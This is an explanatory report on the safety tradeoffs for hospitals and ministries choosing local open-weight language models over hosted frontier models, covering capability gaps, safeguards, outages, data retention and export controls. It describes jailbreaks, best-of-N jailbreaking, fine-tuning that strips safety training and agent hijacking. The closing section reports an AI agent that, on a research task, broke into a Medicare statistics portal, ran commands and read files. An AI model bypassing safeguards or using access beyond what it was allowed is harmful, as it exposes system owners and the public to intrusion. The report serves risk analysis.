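# Safety tradeoffs when sensitive sectors deploy local open-weight models instead of frontier models

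## The choice between a local model and a frontier model

Hospitals, ministries and armed forces that want to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have two broad options. They can pay for access to a frontier model, one of the most capable available, which usually runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud company. Or they can download a model that its developer has published, generally a less capable one, and run it locally on their own servers. Many sensitive bodies prefer to run their own, because confidential records then stay in the building and the work does not depend on a foreign company. This may not make harm in daily work less likely, because some kinds of failure may become rarer and others more common.

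The university hospital Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels runs its own language model. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the hospital's patient-record system that summarises files, looks up results and drafts notes. The assistant uses Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It runs on a $400,000 server with eight high-end graphics processors, and no patient data leave the hospital's network. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 staff and students held 14,910 conversations with it.

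Researchers at Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, a group of five London hospitals, used a frontier model rather than a local one to write discharge summaries, the letters that sum up a hospital stay. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, they accessed OpenAI's GPT-4 through a private connection to Microsoft's cloud and worked from records without names or dates.

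### Open weights, frontier capability and local hosting

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls a model open-weight if anyone can download its parameters, modify them and train them further. It avoids the term "open source" because many such releases leave out the training data or the full code. A hospital that runs Qwen can therefore alter the model without being able to check what data it was trained on.

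A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. An organisation deploys a model locally when it runs the model on servers it controls.

Open-weight models are often run locally, but they need not be. The developers of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, also sell access to them as a service. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the developers' advertised prices to estimate that one long hacking test costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with closed models from the American company Anthropic. A ministry that buys such access still sends its documents to an outside company, but unlike a customer of a closed service, it can take the same weights to another host.

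Closed models can also run locally. Google made its closed Gemini models generally available in August 2025 for "air-gapped" data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). There is also a connected version, which is harder to call local. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes it as hardware in the customer's data centre that Google manages. OpenAI, Microsoft and the German software company SAP planned something between local and cloud deployment for German public bodies in 2026, with closed models on SAP's Delos Cloud.

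*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes governments' options. A ministry can pay by the token (a word or piece of a word) for a model on someone else's computers, or buy a dedicated copy inside an approved cloud. It can license a closed model and adapt it in a secure environment, adapt an open-weight model, or train one from scratch. Control, cost and the skills the ministry needs all increase from the first option to the last.

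### Two meanings of "weaker"

The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones (four to seven months for hacking skills, on the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of mid-2026), but they are very large. Lu and colleagues list DeepSeek V3 at 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 at a trillion. At the usual precision, each parameter takes one or two bytes, so a trillion-parameter model needs at least a terabyte of fast memory, which means a large server or a cluster of them. Many of these models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. This reduces computation but doesn't save much memory, because the model may need any of its parameters for the next token.

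The other gap is between a frontier model and the model an institution can afford to run. Griot and colleagues acknowledge that most hospitals can't afford their server, and point to lighter set-ups for under $50,000. The review *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma among the models that run on fairly modest hardware.

Running a local model can cost more than using a cloud service, even on modest hardware. The university hospital in Magdeburg runs a 90-billion-parameter Llama model on a single H100 GPU. Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* that this costs €150 per million tokens, about ten times the price of a public cloud service. They think institutions may accept the higher cost for data sovereignty and independence, but suspect that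 rented virtual machines in Europe would be a better balance.

Lausanne University Hospital's rules kept patient data away from outside services, and its test server had three older graphics cards with 72 gigabytes of memory in total. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, therefore compared only models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. The best of them could find a planted fact in a discharge letter almost every time, but none satisfied clinicians with its suggestions for diagnosis and treatment. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones of the same size should do better. Cost also pushed a government project in Singapore towards smaller models. Lu and colleagues report that the team behind SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, had worked up to 70 billion parameters but went back down to 27 billion because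 users in the region found large models too expensive to run.

The best open-weight models are not far behind frontier models, but a hospital like Lausanne's cannot infer much from this because it cannot run them. For most organizations in sensitive sectors, the realistic alternative to a frontier service is a local model with between a few billion and about a hundred billion parameters. Saint-Luc, whose model has 235 billion, is better equipped than most.

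### What comes with the download

A frontier service includes much besides the model. Some of it is in the weights and comes with a download, but the rest stays with the provider.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its effect is in the weights, so a hospital that downloads the model gets it too. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, can still work on a local copy just as on a hosted one. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people who hold the weights can also often reverse the training easily. This matters less for a hospital, which has little reason to remove the refusals from its own copy, though it can lose them by accident.

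The accident would most likely come from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset to fit it to a task, language or style. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters to match its house style. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can damage the protections the developer built into them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples are enough to deliberately undo current protections within minutes. Özcan and colleagues warn that well-meaning users can also weaken these protections, and that standard evaluations often miss the change.

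System-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account controls that a model's operator puts around it. A provider can screen every prompt and answer, look for patterns of abuse and ban users. These safeguards are not part of the weights, and although developers sometimes publish a content filter alongside an open-weight model, the hospital has to install it, run it and decide how to respond when it flags something. Saint-Luc built its own controls. The assistant can open only those files that the doctor using it is already allowed to see, logs record each access, and the project team reviews reported faults every month. These controls mainly address privacy and clinical error, and focus less on deliberate abuse by users or outsiders.

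Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Lu and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely do this before releasing a model. A hospital that downloads a red-teamed model gets only part of the benefit. If testers find a trick that works and the developer retrains the model against it, the downloaded weights include the fix. But the testers' findings apply to the system they attacked. A hospital that adds its own instructions, document feeds and tools has made a different system and must arrange its own red-teaming. Before a new model goes live at Saint-Luc, the hospital tests it on medical exam questions and its own standard tasks, and then selected physicians try it in real clinical work. These are sensible checks on the quality of the answers, but they don't test what an attacker could make the system do.

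### Counting operational risk

Operational risk is the expected harm to an organisation and the people it serves from using a system in its daily work. Public debate about open weights is mostly about a different risk, which is what strangers might do with them. Once a developer has released a model, anyone can remove its safeguards and run copies without monitoring, and the developer cannot undo the release. A hospital that downloads the model hardly changes this risk, because the weights are already public. The hospital is still exposed to it in one way, because an attacker can download the same model and practise attacks on it.

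A simple sum keeps the different kinds of failure apart:

$$R = \sum_k n_k \, p_k \, (1 - c_k) \, h_k$$

For each kind of failure $k$, $n_k$ is the number of exposures in a given period, such as questions to the model or hours in which staff need it. The probability of failure at each exposure is $p_k$, the share of failures that a control catches in time is $c_k$, and the average harm from a failure that is not caught in time is $h_k$. These terms can describe a wrong dose in a summary or an outage, for which the control is a fallback such as a second model or a paper procedure.

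Saint-Luc's users sent 20,225 messages in about five months. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the answers contained a serious error and that doctors caught nine in ten of those. About 40 errors would get through. A model with half the error rate would let through the same number in a hospital where doctors caught only eight in ten. So comparing two models' error rates is of little use without knowing how many errors doctors catch.

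Real values are hard to obtain. In Saint-Luc's pilot, doctors rated only 47 of 815 answers, which Griot and colleagues say is too few to establish how common errors were. The terms also affect one another, because staff may check a better model's answers less carefully or use it for more dangerous work. The sum is also an average, so a thousand small mistakes and one leaked patient database could produce the same total, though few hospital directors would regard them as equal.

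### The two arguments

The case that local models raise operational risk goes like this:

1. On the same work, a model that the institution can afford to run makes more errors than a frontier model.
2. It gives in more often to harmful requests and to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a tool-using model reads. Fine-tuning can make both worse.
3. The provider's filters, monitoring and account controls do not come with the weights, and the institution does not build equally good ones.
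4. The institution tests less thoroughly before use than a frontier developer does, and repairs faults more slowly.
5. The resulting harm outweighs whatever the institution gains in continuity and confidentiality.

If all five premises hold, the local model is the riskier choice. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* gives some support to the premise about errors, since the open-weight models it tested did worse on radiology reports than OpenAI's closed GPT-5.3 Chat. The premise about testing draws on Lu and colleagues, who report that there are very few specialists in model training and red-teaming worldwide and that a ministry has to compete with AI companies to hire them. The last premise is the hardest to establish because it depends on the size of the effects, and the other four give only their direction.

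The opposing case, that local models lower risk, also has five premises:

1. A model on the institution's own servers keeps working when a provider's does not, as during the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.
2. Records that never leave the institution's network cannot leak from a provider or come within reach of a foreign government through one.
3. The model stays the same until the institution changes it, so the version that staff tested is the version they use.
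4. Most of the work is simple enough for a smaller model, and limits on what the model may see and do keep its extra errors from causing much harm.
5. The institution can supply the missing safeguards itself, and does.

The conclusion depends heavily on the last two premises. An institution could have perfect continuity and confidentiality and still come out worse if its model made frequent mistakes that nobody caught. The two sides contradict each other only about whether institutions actually build the safeguards. Both could be right about errors, since a smaller model may be less accurate overall but still good enough for looking things up in a file.

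Continuity and confidentiality are also arguments for local deployment more than for open weights. A closed Gemini model in an air-gapped data centre keeps records in the building as well as an open-weight model does, and it would keep running during an outage at Google. However, Google could decline to renew the contract, whereas an institution that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running its copy.

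## Continuity of service and control of data

Institutions host models locally mainly to avoid two risks: losing service and having records exposed through a provider. Both became more pressing in June 2026. The US government's intervention left customers without Anthropic's newest models for more than two weeks, and Anthropic began keeping prompts from customers to whom it had promised by contract to keep nothing.

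### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order to suspend the two models that Friday at 5:21 pm Eastern time, which was 11:21 pm in Brussels. The government cited national security but did not specify its concern in the letter. It told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order therefore shut out users such as a Belgian doctor, while an American citizen could in principle have kept access.

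In practice, Anthropic cut off every customer. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need such checks. If providers build them, a similar order could shut out foreign hospitals while American ones keep working, and there would probably be less pressure to lift it.

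A report by researchers at Amazon triggered the suspension. They had found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards, and it identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic objected that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Whoever was right, a hospital using Fable had done nothing to cause the suspension and could not have predicted it.

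Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, and Anthropic gave them no date. This delay matters for public bodies because they often buy models through a cloud company, as the London hospitals did with GPT-4.

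Anthropic had also added a filter to the restored service. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding. When it blocks a request, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead.

### How much service customers lost

Fable was offline for about 18 days. Spread over a year, that gives an availability of

$$A = 1 - \frac{18}{365} \approx 0.95$$

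For comparison, a service with 99.9% availability is down for less than nine hours a year. But the 95% figure is a poor forecast because it comes from a single event and depends on the period chosen. Availability was about 90% when measured from Fable's launch to early December 2026.

The average also doesn't show how the downtime was distributed. A model that was down for 70 minutes every day would have the same 95% availability. A clinic could plan around a daily gap, but an unbroken 18-day outage would leave it with either a large backlog or a different way of working.

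The strongest reply is that customers lost only Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and kept access to the models they had been using the week before. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few hospitals can have come to depend on it.

The order did not affect the Brussels hospital Saint-Luc, which uses a local model, but its usage gives a sense of scale. Staff sent roughly 135 messages a day, so an 18-day outage would affect about 2,400 requests. If an older model could handle 95% of them, about 120 would be left unhandled. The 95% is invented, but it doesn't seem too generous for summaries and look-ups.

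The consultancy Forrester draws a similar lesson in *Total Recall*, which blames reliance on a single supplier more than US government oversight and suggests local models and providers from other regions as back-ups. The region matters because a hospital with contracts at two American companies is well protected against a technical fault at one of them, but much less so against a government that can give orders to both. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request, at first to government-approved partners.

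Public bodies can also lose access to a model through a dispute with its supplier. Wingrove and Metz describe how contract talks between Anthropic and the US Defense Department broke down over limits the company wanted on military use. The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 and began to look for other providers. With an open-weight model there would have been less to dispute, because a developer that has published its weights has little practical control over how an army uses its copy. Users could still have lost the model, however, since a ministry can ban a local model as easily as a hosted one.

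Local servers break down too. The hospital in Magdeburg runs its model on a single graphics processor, and if that fails, the assistant stops until someone repairs or replaces it. A local system would have to be down for more than 18 days in a year to do worse than Fable did. Most technical departments could avoid that, but they would have to do the repairs themselves.

Some failures disable a whole site. Scale AI's *The Cost of Control* (2026) cites the 2021 fire that destroyed a data centre run by the French company OVHcloud, and the Russian missiles aimed at Ukrainian data centres in 2022. Scale AI works with governments on AI systems and has an interest in persuading them not to build everything at home. Still, the examples support its point that keeping all processing in one country can concentrate risk, and the risk is even more concentrated for an institution with only one server room.

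### What a provider can see and keep

A hosted model must receive a prompt in readable form to answer it, so the customer's confidentiality depends on how long the provider keeps the text, who may read it and who can force the provider to hand it over.

For business customers who connect their own software to its models, Anthropic usually deletes prompts and answers within 30 days, with exceptions for enforcing its rules and complying with the law. Some customers negotiated "zero data retention", under which Anthropic stores nothing. For Fable 5, Anthropic made 30 days the minimum storage period, both on its own platforms and on cloud companies' platforms. Forrester points out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that this requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements. A hospital whose rules forbade any outside storage could keep using older Claude models on the old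 terms, but could not use Fable 5.

The reason for retaining data was safety. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each may look harmless alone, and the pattern appears only when software compares them. The same is true of espionage or extortion campaigns split into many small tasks. Stolen accounts are another reason. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse involved login credentials taken from business customers, which is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. The stored data can therefore protect the customer too. A hospital that runs a local model avoids the retention but also loses this monitoring, so it has to notice for itself when an intruder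 is using a doctor's account.

By default, Anthropic employees cannot read the stored conversations. If automated systems flag something as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless they were flagged or the law requires the company to keep them.

Many regulated customers still found this difficult. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 of them, and a public beta followed in November. The system stores prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Software run by Anthropic or the cloud provider scans them for signs of misuse and sends any warning to the customer's security staff. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants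 to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the warnings contain neither prompts nor answers, and that no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations.

The old terms have also partly returned. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the default retention period for Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2 is still 30 days, but eligible customers can use them with zero retention for internal work until they move to the new system. Anthropic may change or withdraw this arrangement, so a hospital that relies on it could lose the model or its confidentiality terms.

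| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers are stored | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Fable, default terms | With Anthropic or the cloud company, normally for 30 days | Automated systems; a few approved reviewers if something is flagged |
| Fable, all Enterprise Frontier Safeguards options on | In the customer's cloud account, under its own keys | Automated systems; the customer's own staff |
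| Open-weight model on a local server | On the institution's server, for as long as it chooses | The institution's staff, and anyone who breaks in |

None of the hosted arrangements fully protects data from foreign law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid legal order can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored abroad, for example on a server in Frankfurt. Scale AI estimates that American companies hold roughly 80% of the EU's cloud market. Zero retention helps because it leaves little to hand over. Customer-held keys also help, but they cannot completely prevent the provider from accessing the text, because its monitoring software has to read the text to scan it.

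How much this matters depends on the institution. The case for local hosting is much stronger for a defence ministry's planning papers than for a Belgian patient's discharge letter, which an American prosecutor is unlikely to want.

### What local hosting leaves unsolved

When an institution runs a model locally, its data do not pass through the provider, even if the developer is in a country that the institution distrusts. The weights cannot send data anywhere unless the software around them has a network connection, so Saint-Luc's patient data do not reach Alibaba.

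Someone still has to secure the records, however. With Saint-Luc's traffic, a provider that deleted everything after 30 days would hold about 4,000 messages at any time, while a hospital that kept its own logs for a year would hold about 49,000. If the hospital's server were badly secured, a break-in there could expose about twelve times as many of its messages as a break-in at the provider. A large provider is a more attractive target, but it also has more security staff than a hospital.

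An intruder in the hospital's network may not need the logs, because an assistant connected to the patient-record system can find and summarise files for them. Employees can misuse the assistant too. If it can open every record, a receptionist can ask it about a neighbour's illness, even though no data leaves the building. Saint-Luc's access limits prevent this, and they would work equally well with a hosted model.

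Local hosting reduces the number of organisations that hold the data but makes the institution's own security more important. This is probably a gain for a hospital with a competent security team, but it may not be for one that is slow to install updates and gives everyone broad access.

### Developers, chips and China's draft controls

An institution that runs its own model still depends on the model's developer. The local models that hospitals use come mostly from Alibaba in China and from Meta, Google and OpenAI in the United States. Scale AI judges that most attempts by governments to build national models have disappointed, with SEA-LION in Singapore among the exceptions. Many advanced chips also make the institution dependent on suppliers, often foreign ones, because they need driver updates, security patches and contact with licence servers. A server can usually run for some time without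 new patches, but it becomes less secure.

The supply of new Chinese models became less certain in 2026. Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones over the summer, and Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* warned against taking future open releases for granted. The government published draft export controls on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would control 23 AI technologies, and that exporters had to register certain transfers from 16 October. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

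The Chinese draft is almost the opposite of the American order, which restricted the use of a hosted service. It would control transfers of the technology itself, such as the deployment of a restricted model on servers abroad, but not hosted services, including websites, apps and access for other companies' software. A foreign ministry that moved from an American service to a local Chinese model would avoid the kind of order that affected Fable, but its future upgrades could fall under the Chinese rules.

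According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article from the magazine Nanfengchuang, a large model would count as restricted under the draft if it used at least $10^{26}$ computing operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters, ranked among the world's ten most capable models, or was trained on data that China classes as important. The draft would ban export altogether if the training data belonged to the stricter class of "core" data.

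Most of the models that hospitals can run would fall well below the limits on size. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, this gives

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 3 \times 10^{13} = 1.8 \times 10^{25}$$

which is less than a fifth of the threshold. The data conditions are less predictable because they apply to models of any size, and a foreign hospital has no means of checking what a Chinese developer trained on.

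Two exemptions also favour open weights. Technology that is already public, through open release or academic papers, falls outside the controls. 荣 expects this to protect DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose full weights are already online under a permissive licence, and the open versions of the larger Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. New open releases would need a licence, but it would be granted automatically. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes approval as almost immediate and adds that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and released models. However, the source is friendly to the policy and describes only its first week. Officials who now issue licences automatically could also start scrutinising applications later.

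The exemption for public technology partly reflects the fact that a developer cannot turn off a model that a hospital has downloaded. The hospital's copy is complete, and deleting the original from a website does not affect copies on other people's disks. A government could ban use of the model in its own territory, but neither Beijing nor Washington could disable a server in Brussels that is not connected to them.

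Future versions are different because they exist only on the developer's computers until it publishes them. A company or a government can stop the supply by not releasing them. A hospital would then still have a working model, but it would slowly go out of date. If all open releases stopped while closed models kept improving, the open models' lag of a few months would grow by a month every month. That might be tolerable for years for summarising discharge letters, but it would matter much sooner to a ministry that uses its model to defend networks against attackers with newer ones.

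## Errors from weaker capability, and limits on damage

A local model can put the wrong dose in a discharge letter even if it stays online and leaks no data. How much more often it will do this than a frontier model is hard to estimate from published scores, because the gap between open-weight and frontier models is small on some tests and very large on others.

### Public and unpublished tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2 in July 2026. It judged the model probably the most capable open-weight one at its release that June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers nine benchmarks, including these four (scores in per cent):

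| Benchmark | Task | Public? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions, multiple choice | Yes | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | Yes | 74.5 | 79.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing reported faults in real software | Yes | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another programming language | No | 41.7 | 78.0 |

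GLM-5.2 scored slightly above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, but the difference could be due to chance. The 36-point gap between them on PortBench is too large to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 did about as well on PortBench as GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, had done in CAISI's tests that spring.

Part of the explanation is probably that PortBench is unpublished. Questions published online can end up in a model's training text, and the model may then partly remember the answers. SWE-Bench Verified also tests programming, but its problems are public, and the gap there is only six points.

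But the tasks also differ. PortBench requires a whole working program, which takes many steps, and small differences in reliability add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake in 82% of attempts. At 98% per step, that falls to 67%. The gap should therefore be smaller for a hospital that wants a model to answer single questions than for one that wants it to work through a patient's file and prepare a referral.

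Old tests also become so easy that they no longer separate good models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so comparing all models on one fixed set is a mistake. Scores near the top of the scale can also make models look closer than they are. GLM-5.2 got 8.6% of the GPQA questions wrong and GPT-5.5 got 4.5% wrong, so if the difference is real, GLM-5.2 makes nearly twice as many errors.

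Developers also choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the American frontier in April 2026. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind, using tests fixed in advance, some of them unpublished. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China in AI, but fixing the tests beforehand left it less room to favour American models.

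CAISI combines the results into one scale with a method from school examinations, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. With ability $a$ and difficulty $d$ in points, the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d-a)/400}}$$

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point gap that means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times better. If GPT-5.5 solved a task 99% of the time, the formula would predict that DeepSeek solves it 88% of the time. This is a rough guide at best for a hospital, because the formula treats ability as a single quantity and none of the tests involved discharge letters.

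### Months behind the frontier

Researchers often measure the gap by how long ago a closed model first reached the level of today's best open-weight one. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. For hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute estimates a delay of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. The delay was four months on 70 short tasks and nearly seven on simulated attacks against whole networks. The institute warns against extending this estimate to other abilities.

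Newer estimates don't show a clear trend. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, estimates that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is six to seven months behind in hacking skills. Epoch AI uses different tests from those behind the British estimate, so the gap may not have widened since then.

The most recent figures for general ability are from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a level that a public closed model reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A ministry that bans Chinese models therefore falls about three months further behind.

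The delay also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. An institution that replaces its model once a year adds an average of six months to the delay it had when it downloaded the weights. All of these estimates are for the largest open-weight models, so the delay for most hospitals is at least this long.

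### Everyday work

A delay of some months matters only if the older level of ability isn't good enough for the work. Epoch AI tested this by giving six models 11 of its own office tasks, such as designing a graphic, writing a short research report or building a data tool. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The closed frontier models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with that.

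Eleven tasks at one research organisation are not much evidence, and they resemble the work of a ministry's policy analysts more than summarising a file for a ward doctor.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more favourable to open weights, which Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, has long supported. It uses data from METR, an independent evaluator that measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. Mozilla estimates that open models trail by 4.4 months, and that the manageable task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The ratio between the two is then

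$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

so if a closed model can handle tasks of 12 hours, an open one can handle about seven. Mozilla concludes that for tasks under eight hours either kind will do.

That conclusion is too generous for a hospital, because a model at its limit fails half the time. A programmer can run tests to find broken code and ask again, but a doctor who receives a wrong summary may have no such warning. Both kinds of model are much more reliable on tasks far below their limits, and a discharge letter takes minutes rather than hours. But the METR measure does not show whether a model gets one in a hundred such letters wrong or one in a thousand.

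Errors also depend on the type of task. The small models tested in Lausanne were much better at finding facts than at advising on diagnosis, but even simple reading can go wrong. In the radiology study that favoured GPT-5.3 Chat, the models only had to decide whether a report described a finding as present or absent. A model that overlooks the word "no" in such a report can record a tumour that the report ruled out.

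Smaller languages add another source of error. CAISI's science and programming tests are in English, so a hospital in Tallinn cannot assume that its local model will do as well in Estonian. Models have much less text to learn from in Estonian than in English. A small model has less capacity to make up for this, so it probably trails a frontier model by more in Estonian than in English.

However, commercial providers have little reason to work on a language with few paying customers. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds its own speech models for Māori. An institution in that position may do better with an open model trained further on its language than with a stronger general model.

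### Compression to fit local hardware

Institutions often compress a model to fit their hardware. The usual method, quantisation, stores each parameter with fewer bits, much like rounding prices to the nearest ten cents. A model with $N$ billion parameters at $b$ bits each needs about $N \times b / 8$ gigabytes of memory, plus room for the text being processed.

| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
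|---|---|---|---|
| 24 billion (the largest tested in Lausanne) | 48 GB | 24 GB | 12 GB |
| 90 billion (Magdeburg) | 180 GB | 90 GB | 45 GB |
| 235 billion (Saint-Luc) | 470 GB | 235 GB | 118 GB |

A graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory cannot hold a 90-billion-parameter model even at eight bits, but can hold it easily at four.

Rounding loses information, so CAISI checked whether compression had significantly damaged the version of GLM-5.2 it ran. This was the eight-bit version, which appears to be the one the developer serves to its own customers. CAISI repeated two of the developer's tests, GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition, and reproduced the published scores.

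This result is reassuring for eight-bit versions, but both tests require short answers, so they might miss a small loss of reliability that builds up over a long task. It is also weak evidence about four-bit versions, which round much more coarsely. A hospital with one card may have to choose between a large model at four bits and a smaller one at sixteen. The large one is often better, but the hospital should compare them on its own letters and in its own language, because compression can harm some tasks and languages more than others.

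Other details of the set-up can matter more than compression. CAISI used a special prompt from the developer for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A provider makes such adjustments for all its customers, whereas a hospital that runs its own model has to find them itself. The same model can therefore score below its published results when a hospital runs it.

### A year's caseload

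Suppose a group of hospitals uses a model to draft 50,000 discharge letters a year. A frontier model makes a serious error in 2% of them and a local model in 3%. These rates are invented, but a difference of one percentage point is small by the standards of the benchmarks above. If doctors catch nine in ten errors, the number that reach patients or their GPs is

$$50{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 100$$

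with the frontier model and

$$50{,}000 \times 0.03 \times 0.1 = 150$$

with the local one. The choice of model thus costs 50 harmful letters a year, or about one a week. A doctor who signs 500 letters a year would see five more faulty drafts and could easily not notice the difference.

The hospitals could compensate by checking more carefully. To get back to 100 uncaught errors, doctors would have to catch 93.3% of errors instead of 90%. If that took one more minute per letter, it would add 833 hours of work a year, or roughly half a full-time post. That may be reasonable in exchange for keeping records in the building, provided that the doctors spend the extra minute and find the errors.

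The frontier model's advantage would also disappear if doctors trusted it more and caught only 85% of its errors.

Errors matter more when nobody checks the output. If a benefits office used the same two models to sort 50,000 applications automatically, the weaker one would send 500 more to the wrong place, and the office might learn of the mistakes only when people complained. So a local model is easier to justify for drafting than for decisions, at least until the office has measured its error rate.

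### Whether a weaker model can do less damage

Some people see a model's weakness as an advantage, because a model that is bad at finding flaws in software is unlikely to break into anything, whatever it tries. An incident in Australia in June 2026 illustrates the danger they have in mind.

OpenAI's researchers asked an AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, to research public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password.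 It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

The damage seems to have been slight. The portal holds statistics rather than patient records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information, deleted data or retained access. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said on 24 September that there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the agency's network, though investigations were continuing (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

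Discovering the breach took much longer than carrying it out. OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of agent runs and had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed the Australian agency on 10 September at an address for public tip-offs, and staff there first saw the message the following afternoon.

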